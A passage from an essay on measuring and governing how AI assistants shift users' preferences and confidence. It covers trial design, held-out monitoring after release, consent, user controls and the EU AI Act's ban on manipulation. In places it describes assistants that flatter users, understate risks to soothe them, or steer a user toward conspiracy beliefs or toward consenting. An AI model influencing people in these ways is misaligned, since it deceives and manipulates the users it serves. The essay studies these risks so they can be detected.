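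The number of questions matters as well as the number of people. On a set of 20 questions, someone who knows 60% of the answers will often score 11 points higher or lower by luck alone. With five questions, that figure is about 22 points, and the standard deviation would rise from 20 to about 28. The company would then need roughly 480 people per group to finish the study. Using each person's starting score to adjust the final one reduces the number needed. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.6 between the two scores, about 161 people per group are enough.

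A test that finds no significant difference does not show that the new version is safe. With 251 people per group, the margin of error is about 3.5 points. If the new version's users score 2 points higher on over-confidence, the true rise could be anywhere from −1.5 to 5.5 points. A stricter rule is to release only if the top of that range is below 5. Under this rule, the company would delay a version with no effect about 20% of the time.

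Dropout can bias the result even when both groups lose the same share of people. If 30% of the people using the new version leave, and they would have scored 10 points higher on average than those who stayed, the measured average for that version is 3 points too low. The company should try to survey people who stop using the assistant, and pay them to answer.

The test should end with a delayed follow-up. After four weeks, both groups switch to the current version. Four weeks later they answer new questions, which shows whether any gap between the groups has lasted. If a further 20% drop out before the follow-up, the company needs to recruit about 449 people per group instead of 359. To test for preference shaping too, the company can ask participants at each measurement to choose between the same options with the same information.

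Serious harm to a few users may barely change the average. Suppose the new version makes 2% of users 25 points more over-confident and doesn't affect anyone else. The average rises by half a point, and detecting that would take about 25,000 people per group. If the company knew in advance who was susceptible, testing about a dozen of them per group would be enough. It should therefore recruit extra people it has reason to worry about, such as heavy users or people who come to the assistant in distress.

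### Monitoring after release

A four-week test cannot detect changes that take a year. To detect them, the company can keep a small, randomly chosen share of users on the old policy after moving everyone else to the new one. If the other users gradually become more dependent or more certain and this group does not, the new policy is the likely cause. If both groups change equally, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the news or growing experience with chatbots.

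People in the held-out group miss improvements, so the company has to give them urgent safety fixes and limit how long they stay. A group that is a year behind also differs from everyone else by a series of updates, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered. The company can solve this by starting a new held-out group with each major release, but it then has to maintain several old versions at once.

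Monitoring works best with measures that training does not reward. Cursor's staff, for example, noticed Composer's excessive questions from its rate of edits. Developers could track how often users seek a second opinion, how their requests change, and how hard their next message is to predict. Measuring predictability would finally provide evidence on Russell's claim. Developers could also run the same stored prompts through each new version to check whether the assistant has drifted.

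The company also needs to write down in advance what result would make it withdraw a version. A written limit is harder to set aside than testers' impressions, which OpenAI overruled before the GPT‑4o update.

### When influence is wanted

Some influence is welcome, such as the help Alice asked for with her diet. Kanwal and Tran argue that institutions such as schools and public health services shape preferences deliberately and often rightly. In earlier research, they found that students' preferences about education can rest on inaccurate theories of learning, and that correcting those theories changes the preferences. They also accept that how people would develop without intervention is a poor standard for comparison when their existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

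Two of their other proposed constraints help separate teaching from manipulation. One is that the assistant should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. An assistant that soothed Alice by understating the risks of her diet would violate this constraint, but one that taught her to read food labels would not. The constraint does not apply to moral disagreements, and someone still has to judge what counts as an error. The other constraint is that the person should endorse the change when looking back. This is weak on its own, because a successful manipulator also leaves people content. Bob, the user in the theory section whom a recommender turned into a conspiracy believer, would endorse the change.

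Consent given beforehand fills part of that gap. Alice could tell the assistant that she wants to eat more vegetables, that it may remind her and disagree with her but not make her feel guilty, and that she wants to review the arrangement in three months. If she later stops caring about her health, the company can compare that change with what she agreed to. Consent can also settle the case of Diana and her AI trainer. If she asked for exercise reminders while she was energetic, her request gives the assistant a reason to send them that her ratings alone don't provide, though she should still be able to cancel the reminders.

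Consent is a weaker justification for influence that is hidden or slow. People cannot agree to a goal they do not know about, and a general clause in the terms of service does not cover how the assistant might change a user over a year. If the assistant asks for consent after months of conversation, its influence may have led the user to agree. Children and people in a crisis may not be able to consent at all.

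User controls have similar limits. Users who notice a problem benefit from being able to read and delete what the assistant remembers, turn off personalisation or choose a more critical tone. Others may choose flattery, and letting them do so respects their choice but does not protect them from over-confidence. Controls are most useful when the company also shows users information they could not easily gather themselves, such as how often the assistant has disagreed with them this month.

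Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies when a technique materially impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that distort behaviour in harmful ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. But behaviour that an assistant learned from thumbs-up ratings may be hard to describe as purposeful, and a gradual change in Alice's taste for burgers would probably not count as significant harm.
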